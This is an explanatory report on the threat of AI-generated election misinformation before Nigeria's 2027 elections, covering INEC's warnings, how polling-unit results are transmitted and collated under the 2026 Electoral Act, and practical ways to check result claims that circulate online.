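# AI-made misinformation and Nigeria's 2027 elections: the warnings and how to act on them

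## What INEC and journalists warned of in September 2026

Nigeria will hold general elections on two Saturdays in early 2027. On 16 January, voters will choose the president and vice-president, 109 senators and 360 members of the House of Representatives. On 6 February, they will choose state governors and members of the state assemblies. The Independent National Electoral Commission (INEC) runs both elections and keeps the voter register. Its chairman, Joash Amupitan, is a professor and a Senior Advocate of Nigeria, a title given to the country's leading barristers.

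The commission had first set the dates as 20 February and 6 March, but brought both forward when a new Electoral Act replaced the 2022 law, as allAfrica's *Nigeria: Updated - INEC Reschedules 2027 General Election* (2026) reported in February. The Whistler's *2027: INEC Announces Fresh Deadline For Party Primaries* lists eight states that will not elect a governor this time (Anambra, Bayelsa, Edo, Ekiti, Imo, Kogi, Ondo and Osun), which leaves 28 governorships at stake.

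Eighteen people are running for president, according to the final list INEC released on 12 September, which Ugwu (2026) reported in *INEC releases final list of presidential, legislative candidates*. President Bola Tinubu of the All Progressives Congress is seeking a second term, again with Kashim Shettima as his running mate. His best-known challengers are Atiku Abubakar of the African Democratic Congress, a former vice-president, and Peter Obi of the Nigeria Democratic Congress, a former governor of Anambra State. Atiku's running mate is Rotimi Amaechi, a former minister of transportation, and Obi's is Rabiu Kwankwaso, a former governor of Kano State. The other candidates include Sandy Onor of the Peoples Democratic Party, the Oyo State governor Seyi Makinde and the activist Omoyele Sowore, according to News Central's *INEC Publishes Presidential Candidates' Credentials*.

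Presidential campaigning opened on 19 August. Within five weeks, INEC's chairman and a group of journalists had each warned that generative AI, software that produces new text, images, sound or video on request, could corrupt what voters see and hear about the election. Its best-known product is the deepfake, which is a video, recording or image made or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. Forus' *When Democracy Gets Deepfaked* (2026) describes a deepfake in which Tinubu seems to tell a crowd that he supports Chelsea, the English football club, and plans to buy it. Thousands of people shared the clip.

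Anyone who believed that clip and passed it on was spreading misinformation, which covers every false or misleading claim in circulation. Disinformation is the narrower term for claims spread by someone who knows they are false. A fact-checker can usually show that a claim is untrue long before anyone can show what its author knew. Neither term implies the use of AI. For example, a false election timetable that could have been made with a word processor circulated before INEC had set any dates. The commission disowned it in *NO TIME TABLE RELEASED YET FOR 2027 GENERAL ELECTION*.

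### Amupitan's statement of 2 September

Amupitan gave his warning in a keynote address to the annual conference of the Association of Communication Scholars and Professionals of Nigeria in Abuja. Sani Adam, an INEC national commissioner, delivered the address on his behalf, and Victoria Eta-Messi, the commission's director of voter education and publicity, issued a statement with the main points.

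INEC gave this warning on Wednesday, 2 September. The News Agency of Nigeria distributed the statement that day, and Peoples Gazette's *AI disinformation threatens credibility of 2027 elections, INEC warns* (2026) reproduces it under that date. The Guardian Nigeria's *Amupitan, ARCON, VON chiefs to tackle digital threats at ACSPN conference*, published before the event, also listed the conference for 2 and 3 September. A Premium Times article of 22 September, republished as allAfrica's *Nigeria: AI-Generated Fake Results, Deepfakes Could Fuel 2027 Election Misinformation* (2026), puts the warning in August, probably because of an error in the newspaper's own archive. The page data for its original story, *AI-driven disinformation major threat to 2027 general election* (2026), show that it was published on 3 August and last edited on 3 September, with clock times eight minutes apart.

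Amupitan said generative AI had made manipulated video, audio and images cheap to produce and hard to detect, so a fake could reach millions of people before anyone verified it. The Guardian Nigeria's *2027: INEC considers technology audit, mock presidential poll* (2026) gives his examples: a video of election officials announcing results that nobody had declared, a cloned voice passed off as a candidate's, and an altered picture of a ballot paper. He singled out WhatsApp and TikTok because such fakes spread quickly on them.

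Amupitan's other concern was what he called algorithmic microtargeting. Digital platforms let a campaign or an anonymous group select a narrow set of voters by location, ethnicity, religion or online behaviour and send them messages that other voters never see. A candidate could then promise one thing to one community and the opposite to its neighbours. Amupitan feared that voters would gradually lose any common set of facts to argue from. Unlike forgery, this could be done entirely with the candidate's own words, which a tool that detects fakes would not flag.

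The evidence he offered was thin. He cited documented cases of doctored political content in recent West and East African elections, and footage that circulated around Nigeria's 2023 presidential contest, but the published accounts of the speech identify none of them. "Doctored" also covers ordinary editing, which needs no AI. Other accounts of 2023 are similarly loose. The National Democratic Institute, an American organisation that supports elections abroad, summarised a conference at which participants named manipulated audio from that contest as an example of AI-generated content, but their belief does not establish how anyone made the recording. OECD's *INEC Warns of AI-Driven Disinformation Threat to 2027 Nigerian Elections*, an entry in a monitor that uses AI to label news reports, classes the September warning as a hazard rather than an incident because no harm had yet occurred, which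 is fair for a speech about what might happen.

What Amupitan wanted done was more concrete. Arise TV's *2027 Polls* sets out a five-point approach:

- INEC should plan its technology and its public communication together.
- It should have a dedicated team able to answer a falsehood within the same news cycle.
- It should tell the public in advance where the process is vulnerable and what protects it.
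- It should work more closely with media scholars, fact-checkers and technology platforms.
- It should keep investing in media literacy.

He asked ordinary Nigerians to check claims through official channels before sharing them. He also promised that INEC would answer disinformation with better and faster information, and would not restrict legitimate journalism or civic dissent.

Amupitan also acknowledged in the speech that INEC's technology had become a source of public doubt when it underperformed in 2023. News Central's *2027 Polls* reports his view that legitimacy depends on honest communication when systems fall short. Such failures make AI misinformation more dangerous, because a fake result can spread most easily while the real one is late or missing. In early September, four and a half months before the vote, INEC was planning an audit of its election technology but only "exploring"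 a mock presidential election, a full rehearsal of identifying voters, sending results and displaying them. It was still waiting for the full release of its funds.

### The Bagauda Kaltho lecture and its communiqué

The journalists' warning followed on 19 September, at the eighth Bagauda Kaltho Media Lecture. The Africa Media Development Foundation organises the lecture in memory of James Bagauda Kaltho, an investigative journalist who disappeared in 1996, according to Ashenews Daily. The keynote speaker was Dapo Olorunyomi, publisher of Premium Times and head of the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development, which runs the fact-checking project DUBAWA.

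Olorunyomi said journalists faced a hard election because of the growing use of AI to produce "fabricated election results, deepfake videos, manipulated audio and other deceptive content". Fabricated results, which he listed first, are invented vote figures or forged result forms presented as the outcome of an election. Amupitan had touched on them only through the example of a false announcement on video. Olorunyomi added that falsehoods often spread faster than reporters and fact-checkers can respond.

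Titus Usman, who publishes the newspaper Jewel Treasure, and Sekyen Dadik, the foundation's executive director, signed a communiqué after the lecture. Most of its requests were addressed to the press. It asked newsrooms to strengthen their verification systems and train staff in fact-checking, digital verification and AI. It also asked journalists, professional bodies, civil society groups and technology companies to work together to identify manipulated content, and schools, communities and religious organisations to teach people to pause and verify before they share. Olorunyomi wanted wider access to verification tools and institutional support for those who use them. He also named pressures unrelated to AI, including the use of the Cybercrimes Act against the press and poor pay since newspapers' old sources of income collapsed. Underpaid journalists who fear prosecution are less able to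 do the checking that the communiqué asks for.

The lecture added little evidence of AI-made results. The remarks by Olorunyomi that allAfrica published include no example of one. The article itself adds background on manipulated audio, old videos presented as current events and made-up claims about the electoral process, along with the fake endorsements and forged statements that Reuters reported during the 2023 campaign. It mentions only a "potential use" when it discusses AI-generated content and fake results.

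The two September warnings are also not independent of each other. Organisers had listed Olorunyomi for a panel at the conference where Adam read Amupitan's speech, and Olorunyomi's own newspaper reported the lecture. Election officials, communication scholars and editors in Abuja share a worry and repeat it to one another. They may well be right, but the repetition does not add to the evidence.

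### Daily Trust's reply and INEC's later warnings

Daily Trust, an Abuja newspaper, responded in a 30 September editorial, which allAfrica republished as *Nigeria: INEC Must Brace Up for AI Threat* (2026). The newspaper accepted that the threat was real. It said media organisations had documented fake results and fabricated claims around the 2023 polls, and that generative AI could make future ones more sophisticated. It also saw a danger to true information once citizens can no longer easily tell what is authentic.

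The editors told INEC that the warning "must not become a convenient excuse" for poor communication or operational failure, and that Nigerians should not be left believing AI was to blame for whatever goes wrong in 2027. They pointed out that other countries have continued to hold elections since generative AI arrived. They said workshops for press officers would not be enough, and called for a full assessment of the threats to election information, reliable official channels where people can verify claims about polling units and results, and national and state staff who can respond within the same news cycle.

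An electoral commission that has told the public to expect fakes can more easily dismiss a genuine but embarrassing recording, or excuse a late result that is its own fault. A record of what INEC promised, and when, protects against this. Most of its September promises were still plans.

INEC repeated the warning in October and November. In mid-October Amupitan told a forum on AI and democracy that algorithms must never decide the 2027 vote, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria: INEC, Others Seek Safeguards Against AI Threats to 2027 Elections* (2026). On 2 November he said AI was "not an enemy of democracy" but that cloning a public figure's voice no longer took much skill or money, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria: INEC Chairman Says AI Can Strengthen Democracy* (2026). By 25 November, when his press secretary spoke for him at a summit on election risks, INEC had added panic and communal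 violence to its list of dangers and had set up an AI division, allAfrica's *Nigeria: INEC Sets Up AI Unit to Combat Election Misinformation* (2026) reported.

### Four problems under one heading

Speakers on both occasions used "AI-driven disinformation" or a near equivalent for several things that work differently and call for different answers.

The simplest fakes are invented vote totals. Someone types them into a WhatsApp message, or lays them out as a graphic in a broadcaster's colours, and says that a candidate has won. AI adds almost nothing beyond a tidier graphic. Studying the graphic for traces of AI would waste time, because the totals are wrong if they don't match the official record, however the graphic was made.

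In Nigeria, officials first count ballots at the polling unit, where people vote, and record the result on a signed paper sheet called Form EC8A. A forger can change a digit on a photograph of a real sheet, fill in a blank one by hand, or use an image generator to produce a complete fake. Amupitan added "synthetic documents" to his list in early December, as Suleiman (2026) reported in *INEC urges media to amplify truth as AI misinformation mounts*. A picture of a form persuades people more than figures alone, but the forger also has to include a named polling unit, signatures and consistent totals, which other people can check.

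Generative AI makes the biggest difference to false clips of people. Faking a clip of a returning officer, the only official who may declare a winner, once required an impersonator or a skilled editor. A false clip can also affect the election without mentioning it. Dubawa's *AI-generated disinformation looms ahead of Nigeria's 2027 elections* opens with an invented news broadcast that seemed to show soldiers guarding cattle in Yelwata, in Benue State, days after gunmen had killed more than 100 villagers in the state. Such footage sets communities against each other and against the army, whoever is on the ballot. Many false clips involve no AI, though. An old video with a new caption is real footage, so exposing it requires finding out where and when it was filmed.

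In coordinated spreading, a group of people, or one person with many accounts, pushes the same material at the same time so that it looks popular. The material may be fake, misleading or true. No single post reveals the coordination. The signs are timing, repeated wording and who controls the accounts, and only the platforms can see much of this evidence. Microtargeting shows different people different things, which leaves outsiders even less to notice.

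One hoax can combine all of these. Its makers could invent a state's vote totals, write them on a forged form, read them out in a returning officer's cloned voice, and spread the clip through a few hundred accounts. Proving that the voice is cloned would discredit the announcement, but to find the real totals, a voter has to know how INEC produces them.

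## How votes become an official result

Every Nigerian election result starts as figures that an official reads aloud at a polling unit. In a presidential election, other officials add up those figures at ward, local government, state and national centres, a process called collation, until INEC's chairman declares a winner. The Federal Republic of Nigeria's *Electoral Act, 2026* (2026) sets the rules, which rely on two pieces of technology. The Bimodal Voter Accreditation System (BVAS) is a portable device that checks voters' fingerprints or faces and later sends a picture of the result form to INEC. The INEC Result Viewing Portal (IReV) is the public website that shows those pictures.

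| Stage | Record | Who can see it | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Number of accredited voters, held on the BVAS | INEC officials, and the public once the number is on Form EC8A | The number of votes cast |
| Count | Form EC8A, on paper | People at the polling unit hear the figures; party agents hold copies | The BVAS number and the form's own arithmetic |
| Upload | Picture of Form EC8A on IReV | Anyone with internet access | Party agents' copies |
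| Collation | A signed form at each ward, local government, state and national centre | Police and party agents receive copies | The forms from the level below |
| Declaration | Each candidate's score and the winner's name | Anyone, on INEC's notice board and website | The totals from collation |
| Storage | Entry in the National Electronic Register of Election Results | Anyone who pays for a certified copy | All the earlier records |

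### At the polling unit

At the polling unit, a voter hands a permanent voter's card to the presiding officer, the INEC official in charge, who uses the BVAS to confirm the voter's identity. This step is called accreditation. *From Accreditation to Declaration* (2026), a factsheet from the Policy and Legal Advocacy Centre (PLAC) in Abuja, calls the number of accredited voters the baseline for validating everything that follows. If a unit has more votes than accredited voters, the presiding officer must cancel its result under section 51. If a BVAS breaks and no replacement arrives, the election in that unit is void, and INEC must hold another within 24 hours if the missing votes could substantially affect the outcome.

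When voting ends, the presiding officer counts the ballots. A candidate or party agent may demand one recount. The officer then enters each candidate's votes on Form EC8A, signs and stamps it, and announces the result on the spot. The officer's signature and stamp are mandatory, but the Act asks candidates or their agents to countersign only "where available", so a form without countersignatures may still be genuine. INEC's *Regulations and Guidelines for the Conduct of Elections, 2022* (2022) also required officers to paste up Form EC60E, a poster that shows the result to passers-by.

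### From the paper form to IReV

Once the form is complete, section 60(3) requires the presiding officer to send the result to IReV. INEC has redesigned this step for 2027. Lawrence Bayode, its director of information and communication technology, explained the new process at a 17 November meeting covered by allAfrica. The officer photographs Form EC8A with the BVAS, then types the figures into an electronic version of the form. The software rejects an unclear picture and checks that the form belongs to that polling unit. It also checks the arithmetic, compares the typed figures with those on the paper form, and compares the accreditation figure with the BVAS record. If the paper shows 120 votes and the officer types 119, the device flags the difference.

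These checks address mistakes from 2023, when officers uploaded blurred sheets or attached results to the wrong polling unit. Eta-Messi, INEC's publicity director, said some had sent pictures that were not results. She promised that the new system "will block you if your entries are not correct", according to allAfrica. By Bayode's account, however, an officer who has rechecked a flagged figure may still upload it, because software can misread handwriting. The checks should catch careless errors but are weaker against dishonesty, since an officer who writes false figures on the paper and types the same ones will pass, provided the votes do not exceed the number of accredited voters.

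If there is no network, the BVAS stores the result and uploads it automatically when the connection returns. If no election took place at a polling unit, the officer must upload a form giving the reason. So in principle, every polling unit should eventually appear on IReV, and INEC should be able to explain any that never does.

### Collation, declaration and review

The presiding officer delivers the paper form itself under security to the ward collation centre, and candidates or their agents may travel with it. PLAC warns that interference, delay or loss can occur on the way. A picture of it already on IReV offers some protection, because anyone can compare the picture with the form that reaches the ward.

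Before announcing a total, the collation officer must confirm that the number of accredited voters matches the BVAS records and that the votes match the results from the polling units. If someone disputes a figure, under section 62 the officer must consult the original paper result, the BVAS device, and the accreditation data and vote counts sent from the polling unit. If the figure is wrong, the officer must collate again and announce a new one. PLAC considers this stage the core safeguard but thinks officers may apply it unevenly.

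Section 62 does not name IReV. The "votes sent from the unit" are those that the presiding officer passes to the next collation centre under section 60(5), a separate duty from the upload under section 60(3). *IReV uploads different from results transmission for physical collation* (Ede, 2026) reported that Festus Okoye, a former INEC commissioner, drew this distinction in October and called for more public education about it. Officials add up the results at collation centres, and the public can use IReV to check their work. Many voters wrongly assume that INEC's computers add up the results on IReV.

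INEC's chairman, who is the returning officer for the presidential election, then declares the winner. To win, a candidate must have the most votes and meet the constitution's requirement for support across the states.

Under section 65, INEC can review a declaration within seven days. It may act on a report from its own officials if it is satisfied that the returning officer may have declared the result under duress, or knowingly and wilfully broken the collation rules. An honest mistake in adding up votes does not seem to qualify. The 2022 Act gave INEC a broader power, which covered declarations contrary to the law, regulations and guidelines. The Nigerian newspaper Leadership reported that INEC had to issue supplementary regulations because people read that version in so many ways. PLAC's *INEC's Power to Review Election Results Under Section 65* (2026) describes a different gap in the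 new Act, which no longer states who has the final say over disputed ballot papers at collation. The 2022 Act gave that say to the returning officer.

### The upload failure of 2023 and the court rulings

Before the February 2023 election, INEC assured Nigerians that they would see polling-unit results on IReV in real time. The presidential results did not appear in time, and allegations of rigging followed. Eta-Messi now attributes the failure partly to the volume of data from a nationwide contest. Inibehe Effiong, a lawyer who spoke at the same online event in November, did not accept that INEC failed because it had not run a large enough test. He also criticised the commission for taking so long to explain itself.

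INEC changed its position once the dispute reached court. According to PLAC's *Electronic Transmission of Election Results in Nigeria* (2026), the commission argued that its own regulations could not override the Electoral Act, that electronic transmission was not part of legal collation, and that its officials' public assurances had no value as evidence. The courts held that a failure to upload could not by itself invalidate an election, because the duty to upload appeared only in INEC's regulations and guidelines. The Supreme Court also held that IReV is not a collation system.

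The portal can still serve as evidence. In January 2024, in a dispute over the governorship of Zamfara State, the Supreme Court accepted IReV data to settle contested results from the Maradun local government area. In PLAC's interpretation, IReV can help correct a result but does not take precedence over the signed paper.

### The upload requirement and its exception

The 2026 Act makes uploading results a statutory duty. The House of Representatives had voted in December 2025 for real-time upload with no exceptions. The Senate first kept the 2022 wording, then reversed itself on 10 February after public protests, allAfrica reported. The House later accepted the Senate's version, which became law.

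Under that version the presiding officer must upload the result, and an officer who wilfully fails to do so risks at least six months in prison, a fine of at least 500,000 naira, or both. If a communication failure makes transmission impossible, however, Form EC8A "shall at all times remain the primary source of collation and declaration". A polling unit's result can therefore stand without an upload, although the Act still requires a working BVAS for the unit's election to be valid.

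*The Electoral Act 2026*, by the lawyer Collins Okeke, identifies three gaps in the exception. The Act does not define "communication failure", which could mean a missing signal, an overloaded server, a broken device or sabotage. It sets no deadline for the upload, so an officer could send the picture hours later, after the people who watched the count have gone home and can no longer compare it with what they heard. The Act also does not require the officer to record a failure. A losing candidate who doubted the officer's word would have to prove without a log that the network had been working.

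Mike Igini, a former INEC commissioner for Cross River State, made the objection more bluntly. He compared the exception to the "incident forms" that officers once filled in to let people vote when a card reader did not recognise them. He said these forms were notoriously abused. He also feared for the young graduates on national service who staff many polling units, because they may have to tell a crowd that there is no network while people can see a signal on their own phones. Agbakwuru and Umeh (2026) report his remarks alongside the government's case in *E-transmission of poll results can't replace manual*.

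President Tinubu argued that electronic transmission should support the manual count, and that the law had to avoid glitches, confusion and disenfranchisement. Godswill Akpabio, the Senate president, said the paper form could serve in areas with no network because the presiding officer and agents sign it and everyone receives a copy. He said the upload would go through once the officer came within range. Senator Bamidele added that IReV exists for transparency and that an electronic collation system would need separate planning, according to Advocate.ng's *Electoral Act 2026*. Other supporters warned that digital files can be hacked, and that without a paper backup about 40% of the country might be unable to vote for lack of internet, TheNigeriaLawyer reported.

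The 40% argument is weak because voters do not need the internet to vote. Only the officer's device has to connect, and it can do so later. The broader case for paper is strong, because throwing out a village's votes over a missing signal would punish the voters, but it does not address Okeke's complaint. No one would lose their vote if officers had to record when and how an upload failed, or if they had to meet a deadline that allowed for poor coverage. *Real-Time E-Transmission of Results and Its Impact on the 2027 General Elections*, a brief from Nigeria's legislative studies institute, suggests a deadline of 60 to 120 minutes after polls close.

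Lawyers also disagree about how much the Act changed. Okeke believes that it overrides the Supreme Court's view of IReV and that tribunals must now consider the portal's data. The Act's text supports a narrower claim. Refusing to upload results now breaches the Act itself, so the courts' main reason for disregarding such failures in 2023 no longer applies. But section 60 does not make IReV a collation system, and Bayode said in November that the paper form would remain the official record. According to a commentary on allAfrica, the Act creates two sets of evidence without clearly stating which prevails. Tribunals will probably have to decide that question after the election.

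INEC could settle the practical questions through its regulations, but it was slow to produce them. Twenty-five days before the Ekiti State governorship election, the observer group Yiaga Africa was still asking for the rules on transmission and communication failure, according to Leadership reporter Kwen. INEC has since issued its *Regulations and Guidelines for the Conduct of Elections* (2026). In August another group, KDI, objected that the regulations were still not in the official Gazette, where the Act requires INEC to publish its guidelines, according to Daniel's *Group seeks gazzetting of INEC election regulations* (2026).

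Uncertainty remained after the regulations were issued. In late November Effiong was still asking INEC to explain its contingency plans. On 1 December Premium Times asked, in an article on allAfrica, what a presiding officer should do if the polling unit has poor network coverage or the system rejects the form.

### The mock election of 28 November

INEC already had some evidence that uploads work in smaller elections. INEC (2026) said that more than 93% of polling-unit results were on IReV by 2 p.m. on the day after February's council vote in the Federal Capital Territory and several by-elections. It was less clear whether the system could handle a national election.

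On Saturday, 28 November, INEC held the mock election it had still been considering in September. It covered 17,676 polling units, two in each ward and about a tenth of the total. Officials accredited voters, gave them dummy ballots with invented party names, counted the votes and uploaded the results. According to allAfrica, Amupitan watched in Jos and was pleased that the BVAS recognised many voters by fingerprint. He said this had been almost impossible in mock exercises before earlier state elections.

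Correspondents for The Sun, a Nigerian newspaper, found that the BVAS and IReV largely worked but that few people came. At one polling unit in Kano with 2,148 registered voters, nobody had voted by 10 a.m. Yiaga Africa sent observers to 300 units and judged that the BVAS performed well overall, despite some malfunctions. It also found several problems:

- Only 36% of the units it observed had started by 9:30 a.m., an hour after the scheduled opening.
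- Some officers had difficulty uploading result sheets, and some connected the BVAS through their own phones, which Yiaga Africa considered a security risk.
- IReV listed 176,846 polling units, while INEC's official figure was 177,299. The portal was also missing 47 of the 8,838 wards.
- IReV needed stronger controls to stop officers uploading results before 2:30 p.m., when voting was due to end.

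The missing units matter most to anyone checking a result. If IReV does not list a polling unit, the officer there may be unable to publish a genuine form, even with a good signal. INEC can correct a list before January, but it should publish the corrected version so that outsiders can confirm the change.

The exercise was a weaker test of capacity. INEC blames the 2023 failure partly on the volume of data, and a test in a tenth of the polling units does not reproduce the full volume. Yiaga Africa also questioned the choice of units with few registered voters and a history of low turnout. INEC has bought 57,000 more BVAS devices and cut the maximum number of voters for each from 1,250 to 850. That should shorten queues, but it does not add capacity to the servers that receive the pictures.

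Suleiman (2026), in *IPAC accuses INEC of sidelining parties during mock election*, reported that IPAC, the political parties' joint council, also said INEC had not involved parties enough and demanded clarity on electronic results. The African Democratic Congress said it had examined 37,712 mock result sheets on IReV and found no visible metadata, the hidden details in an image file that can show when and on what device someone took the picture. Premium Times noted that the missing metadata does not establish that anyone altered the sheets. Websites often strip such details automatically, but without them outsiders have one less way to test when an officer took a picture.

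### Why delay helps a forger

The people at a polling unit know its result as soon as the officer reads it out. Everyone else has to wait for the photo of the result sheet to reach IReV, and the national total takes much longer. In 2023 INEC declared the winner four days after the vote.

During that wait, anyone can publish a total and claim to have added it up from party agents' copies of Form EC8A. The claim is plausible because agents do hold copies and parties do add them up. INEC cannot respond with the correct total because it does not have one yet. A fake total appeared even for the mock election. allAfrica reported that by the next day INEC was disowning a website that gave a presidential candidate more than five million votes, although no real candidate had been on the ballot.

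The exception in section 60(3) adds to the problem. A genuine result may reach IReV late because of a communication failure, so a missing form does not prove that a claimed result is false. A forger can even cite the missing form as a sign that INEC is hiding something, and after 2023 many Nigerians would find that easy to believe.

The sooner a polling unit's form is published online, the sooner anyone with a phone can disprove a false figure for that unit. A false total for a state or the whole country can take longer to disprove, because checking it by adding up the polling units' figures requires nearly all the forms, and the last ones will probably come from the places with the worst signal.

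## Checking a result that circulates online

People usually see a claimed result as a number in a message, a graphic or a photograph of Form EC8A, and they can rarely tell whether it is true by looking at it. The checks below start with the quickest and work whether or not anyone used AI.

### What kind of figure it is, and whether it could exist yet

A polling unit's result, a running total and a declaration come from different people at different times. An accurate running total can therefore be false if someone presents it as the declared result.

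| What the post contains | Who can give the figure | When it can first exist | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A polling unit's result | The presiding officer, and then anyone who heard it | After the count at that unit | The unit's Form EC8A on IReV |
| A running total | Anyone who adds up forms | Once some forms are public | The forms behind it, and how many there are |
| A declaration | The returning officer alone | After collation ends | INEC's notice board and website |

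The Osun State governorship election of 15 August 2026 shows how early a false result can circulate. Voting ended at 2:30 p.m., and the first form appeared on IReV at about 3:49 p.m., according to Situation Room (2026), a coalition of Nigerian civil society groups. By 6:10 p.m. the portal had 2,266 of 3,763 forms, and an X user had already announced that Bola Oyebamiji of the All Progressives Congress (APC) had won. Dubawa's *#OsunDecides2026* (2026), a live record of checks by the Nigerian Fact-checkers' Coalition, noted that officials were still counting and INEC had not declared a winner. Oyebamiji lost to the sitting governor, Ademola Adeleke of the Accord party.

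A single unit's result can be public long before that. At 7:50 p.m., *#OsunDecides2026* (Ogundapo, 2026) reported that Accord had beaten the APC in the polling unit of Olagunsoye Oyinlola, a former governor. The coalition found the same outcome on IReV, by 125 votes to 85. Officials sometimes treat every early figure as fake, though an unofficial result may be correct. The day after the 2023 presidential vote, the police spokesman warned people to stop spreading "alleged/fake" results and wait for INEC (Adejobi, 2023, *Fake Elections Results in Circulation- Police Spokesperson*).

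The next question is whether the person named had the power to announce the figure. On the Monday after that vote, Bashir Ahmad, an aide to then-President Muhammadu Buhari, posted that the APC had won 14 states and three other parties had won 12 between them. Dubawa's *LIVE FACT-CHECK* (2023) found that INEC had announced the result for only one state, Ekiti, by 9 a.m. that day. Ahmad may have been repeating a party's private count, but a presidential aide cannot declare a result.

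In a real declaration, the official names the office and the election. Telegraph.ng's *FCT polls* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Philip Akpen introduced himself as the returning officer for the Gwagwalada council chairmanship, gave the date of the vote and said the winning candidate was "hereby declared the winner and returned elected". In the presidential election, only Amupitan can declare the winner. The official's name can also show that a recording is old, as it did with a TikTok clip that Dubawa's *#OsunDecides2026* (2026) traced to Osun's previous governorship election.

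Running totals are harder to judge because they can be accurate but mislabelled. Before INEC declared the result of Anambra State's November 2025 governorship election, an X user posted supposedly final figures of 72.5% for the All Progressives Grand Alliance (APGA) and 17.4% for the APC. Dubawa (2025) rated the claim incorrect because INEC had announced nothing by 7:10 a.m. on 9 November, when IReV had 99.33% of the results. But the percentages were about right. INEC later declared APGA's Charles Soludo the winner with 422,664 votes to the APC's 99,445, and the ratio was slightly more than four to one in both the post and the official result. Someone had probably added up the forms on IReV and called the total final. Another post gave Soludo 361,893 votes, about 61,000 too few, which anyone could disprove once INEC had declared the result.

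A running total can mislead even when it is reported honestly. At 2:06 a.m. after the Osun vote, with 3,612 forms uploaded, Arise News' *With 95% Of Results Uploaded, Adeleke Takes Commanding Lead In Osun Election* put Adeleke ahead by 509,057 votes to 425,879 and called the figures provisional. INEC's final figures were 511,067 and 444,814, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Osun Poll*. Only 4% of the polling units were missing from the earlier tally, yet Adeleke's lead fell from about 83,000 to about 66,000. Either voters in the last units overwhelmingly chose Oyebamiji or the earlier tally contained mistakes. Anyone who publishes a running total should give the time and the number of units it covers, and readers should distrust a total published without either.

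### Finding the polling unit on IReV

If the claim concerns a polling unit, the next step is to look up the unit's form. Every unit has a code that gives its state, local government area, ward and unit number. Ndagi (2026), in *Osun Election 2026*, found that IReV's latest upload had come from unit 29/02/04/002 at 5:24:33 p.m. This code refers to unit 2 of ward 4 in Atakumosa West, the second area on INEC's list for Osun, which is state 29. Someone who shares a form should be able to give the unit's code. If the post shows only a ward or state total, a reader has to ask which units it covers.

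The code matters because a genuine form can support a false claim. At 9:06 p.m. on election day in Osun, an X user posted a Form EC8A that gave Accord 120 votes and the APC 81, and wrote that Gboyega Oyetola, a former APC governor, had lost his own polling unit. The Centre for Democracy and Development, a Nigerian civil society organisation, found in *Did APC lose to Accord at former Osun governor Oyetola's polling unit?* (2026) that the form was real but came from unit 13. Checking the picture for signs of editing would therefore have found nothing wrong. Oyetola had voted at unit 10 in the same ward, and the APC won there by 242 votes to none.

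The opposite mistake is to call a genuine form fake. During the Anambra election, the African Democratic Congress (ADC) coalition posted photographs of result sheets on X and said they were fakes meant to discredit the coalition. Quadri (2025), in *#AnambraDecides2025*, compared the photographs with the forms on IReV for four polling units (one in Achalla, one in Uga and two in Obosi) and found them identical.

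Quadri also called the results accurate, but the comparison cannot prove that. A match shows only that the photograph reproduces the form INEC published, and the presiding officer may have written false figures on that form. Dubawa's check of a 2023 claim had a similar weakness. A Twitter user said the Labour Party had won 29,568 votes in Agege, in Lagos, and that INEC had switched this figure to the APC. Dubawa rejected the claim because news reports gave the APC 29,568. If those reports repeated INEC's figures, as such reports usually do, they could not show whether INEC had made the switch. Someone would have to add up the polling unit forms to find out.

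A reader comparing two pictures can check the code, the signature and each party's score in figures and words. An odd layout is weak evidence of forgery. News Times' *INEC Begins Uploading Ekiti Results On IReV* (2026) reports that Yiaga Africa found such a mismatch in the Ekiti governorship election of June 2026. The official Form EC8A had spaces for 15 parties, while the ballot papers listed 19 and INEC's final list of candidates had 14. Someone who expected the three to agree could have taken every genuine form in the state for a forgery.

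### Testing the arithmetic

A reader can test the figures on a form with four simple checks:

- The parties' votes should add up to the number of valid votes.
- Valid votes and rejected ballots together should equal the total votes cast.
- The total votes cast must not exceed the number of accredited voters.
- The number of accredited voters must not exceed the number of registered voters.

The first check helped with a claim from Ila, in Osun, where social media users said INEC had recorded zero votes for Accord at one polling unit instead of 160. Dubawa's fact-checkers found that the form on IReV showed 160 votes for Accord, 111 for the APC and five for smaller parties, which matches the form's total of 276 valid votes.

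The last check sometimes works without IReV. Before the Osun election, INEC published *PU Level PVC Collection for 2026 Osun State Government Election*, which gives the numbers of registered voters and collected voter cards at each polling unit. Aruaji, a unit in the town of Osu, had 755 registered voters, but only 611 had collected their cards. Since voters need a card, a claim that 700 people had voted there would have been false, even though 700 is below the number registered. If INEC published a similar national list before 16 January, people could make the same check while they wait for uploads.

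A small mismatch does not prove forgery, because tired officials make mistakes. EveryVotes, an independent observation project, collated the IReV forms for 3,749 of Osun's 3,763 polling units and found that clerical errors were common. The Guardian Nigeria reported that the numbers of accredited voters on the paper forms also differed from INEC's official total by about 4%. EveryVotes still found the same winner as INEC and almost the same margin. Figures that add up are also only weak evidence that a result is genuine, because a forger can make them add up.

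### The Kuroko result sheet

The clearest example of a genuine form that looked forged comes from Kuroko Health Centre, a polling unit in the Kwali area of the Federal Capital Territory. After the council election of 21 February 2026, people online said the APC had received 1,219 votes there. The unit had 345 registered voters, and officials had accredited 213 of them.

The figure of 1,219 could not have been a real vote count. It could have come from a doctored photograph, an official who inflated the score, or someone who misread the form. Ohaegbu (2026), an ADC supporter writing in the online newspaper News Express, was sure it was fraud and called the form a "mutilation" of the result.

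INEC replied on 24 February, three days after the vote, in *False Claim of Result Manipulation in Kuroko Health Centre Polling Unit*. The form was real and the APC's score was 121. The presiding officer said she had first written 122, then noticed that the total was one vote too high. Officials recounted the ballots in the open and found 121 for the APC. She crossed out the last 2 and squeezed a 1 in front of it, which left four digits in the box: 1, 2, 1 and a crossed-out 2. Ajayi (2026) reported in *FCT Polls* that people online had misread this correction as 1,219.

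Several details support this explanation. Ohaegbu read the same box as 1,212, so the critics disagreed about the last digit, as one would expect if somebody had crossed it out. INEC said the officer had also corrected the score in words and that party agents had signed the form. It attached the next form in the chain, the ward collation form EC8B, and said that this also showed 121 votes for the APC. A reader could have checked the score in words and the ward form without relying on the officer's account.

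INEC's technical argument was weaker. The commission said manipulation was "technically impossible in the manner described" because the officer had typed 121 into the BVAS, which would have rejected 1,219. This argument rules out a four-digit score but not a smaller false one.

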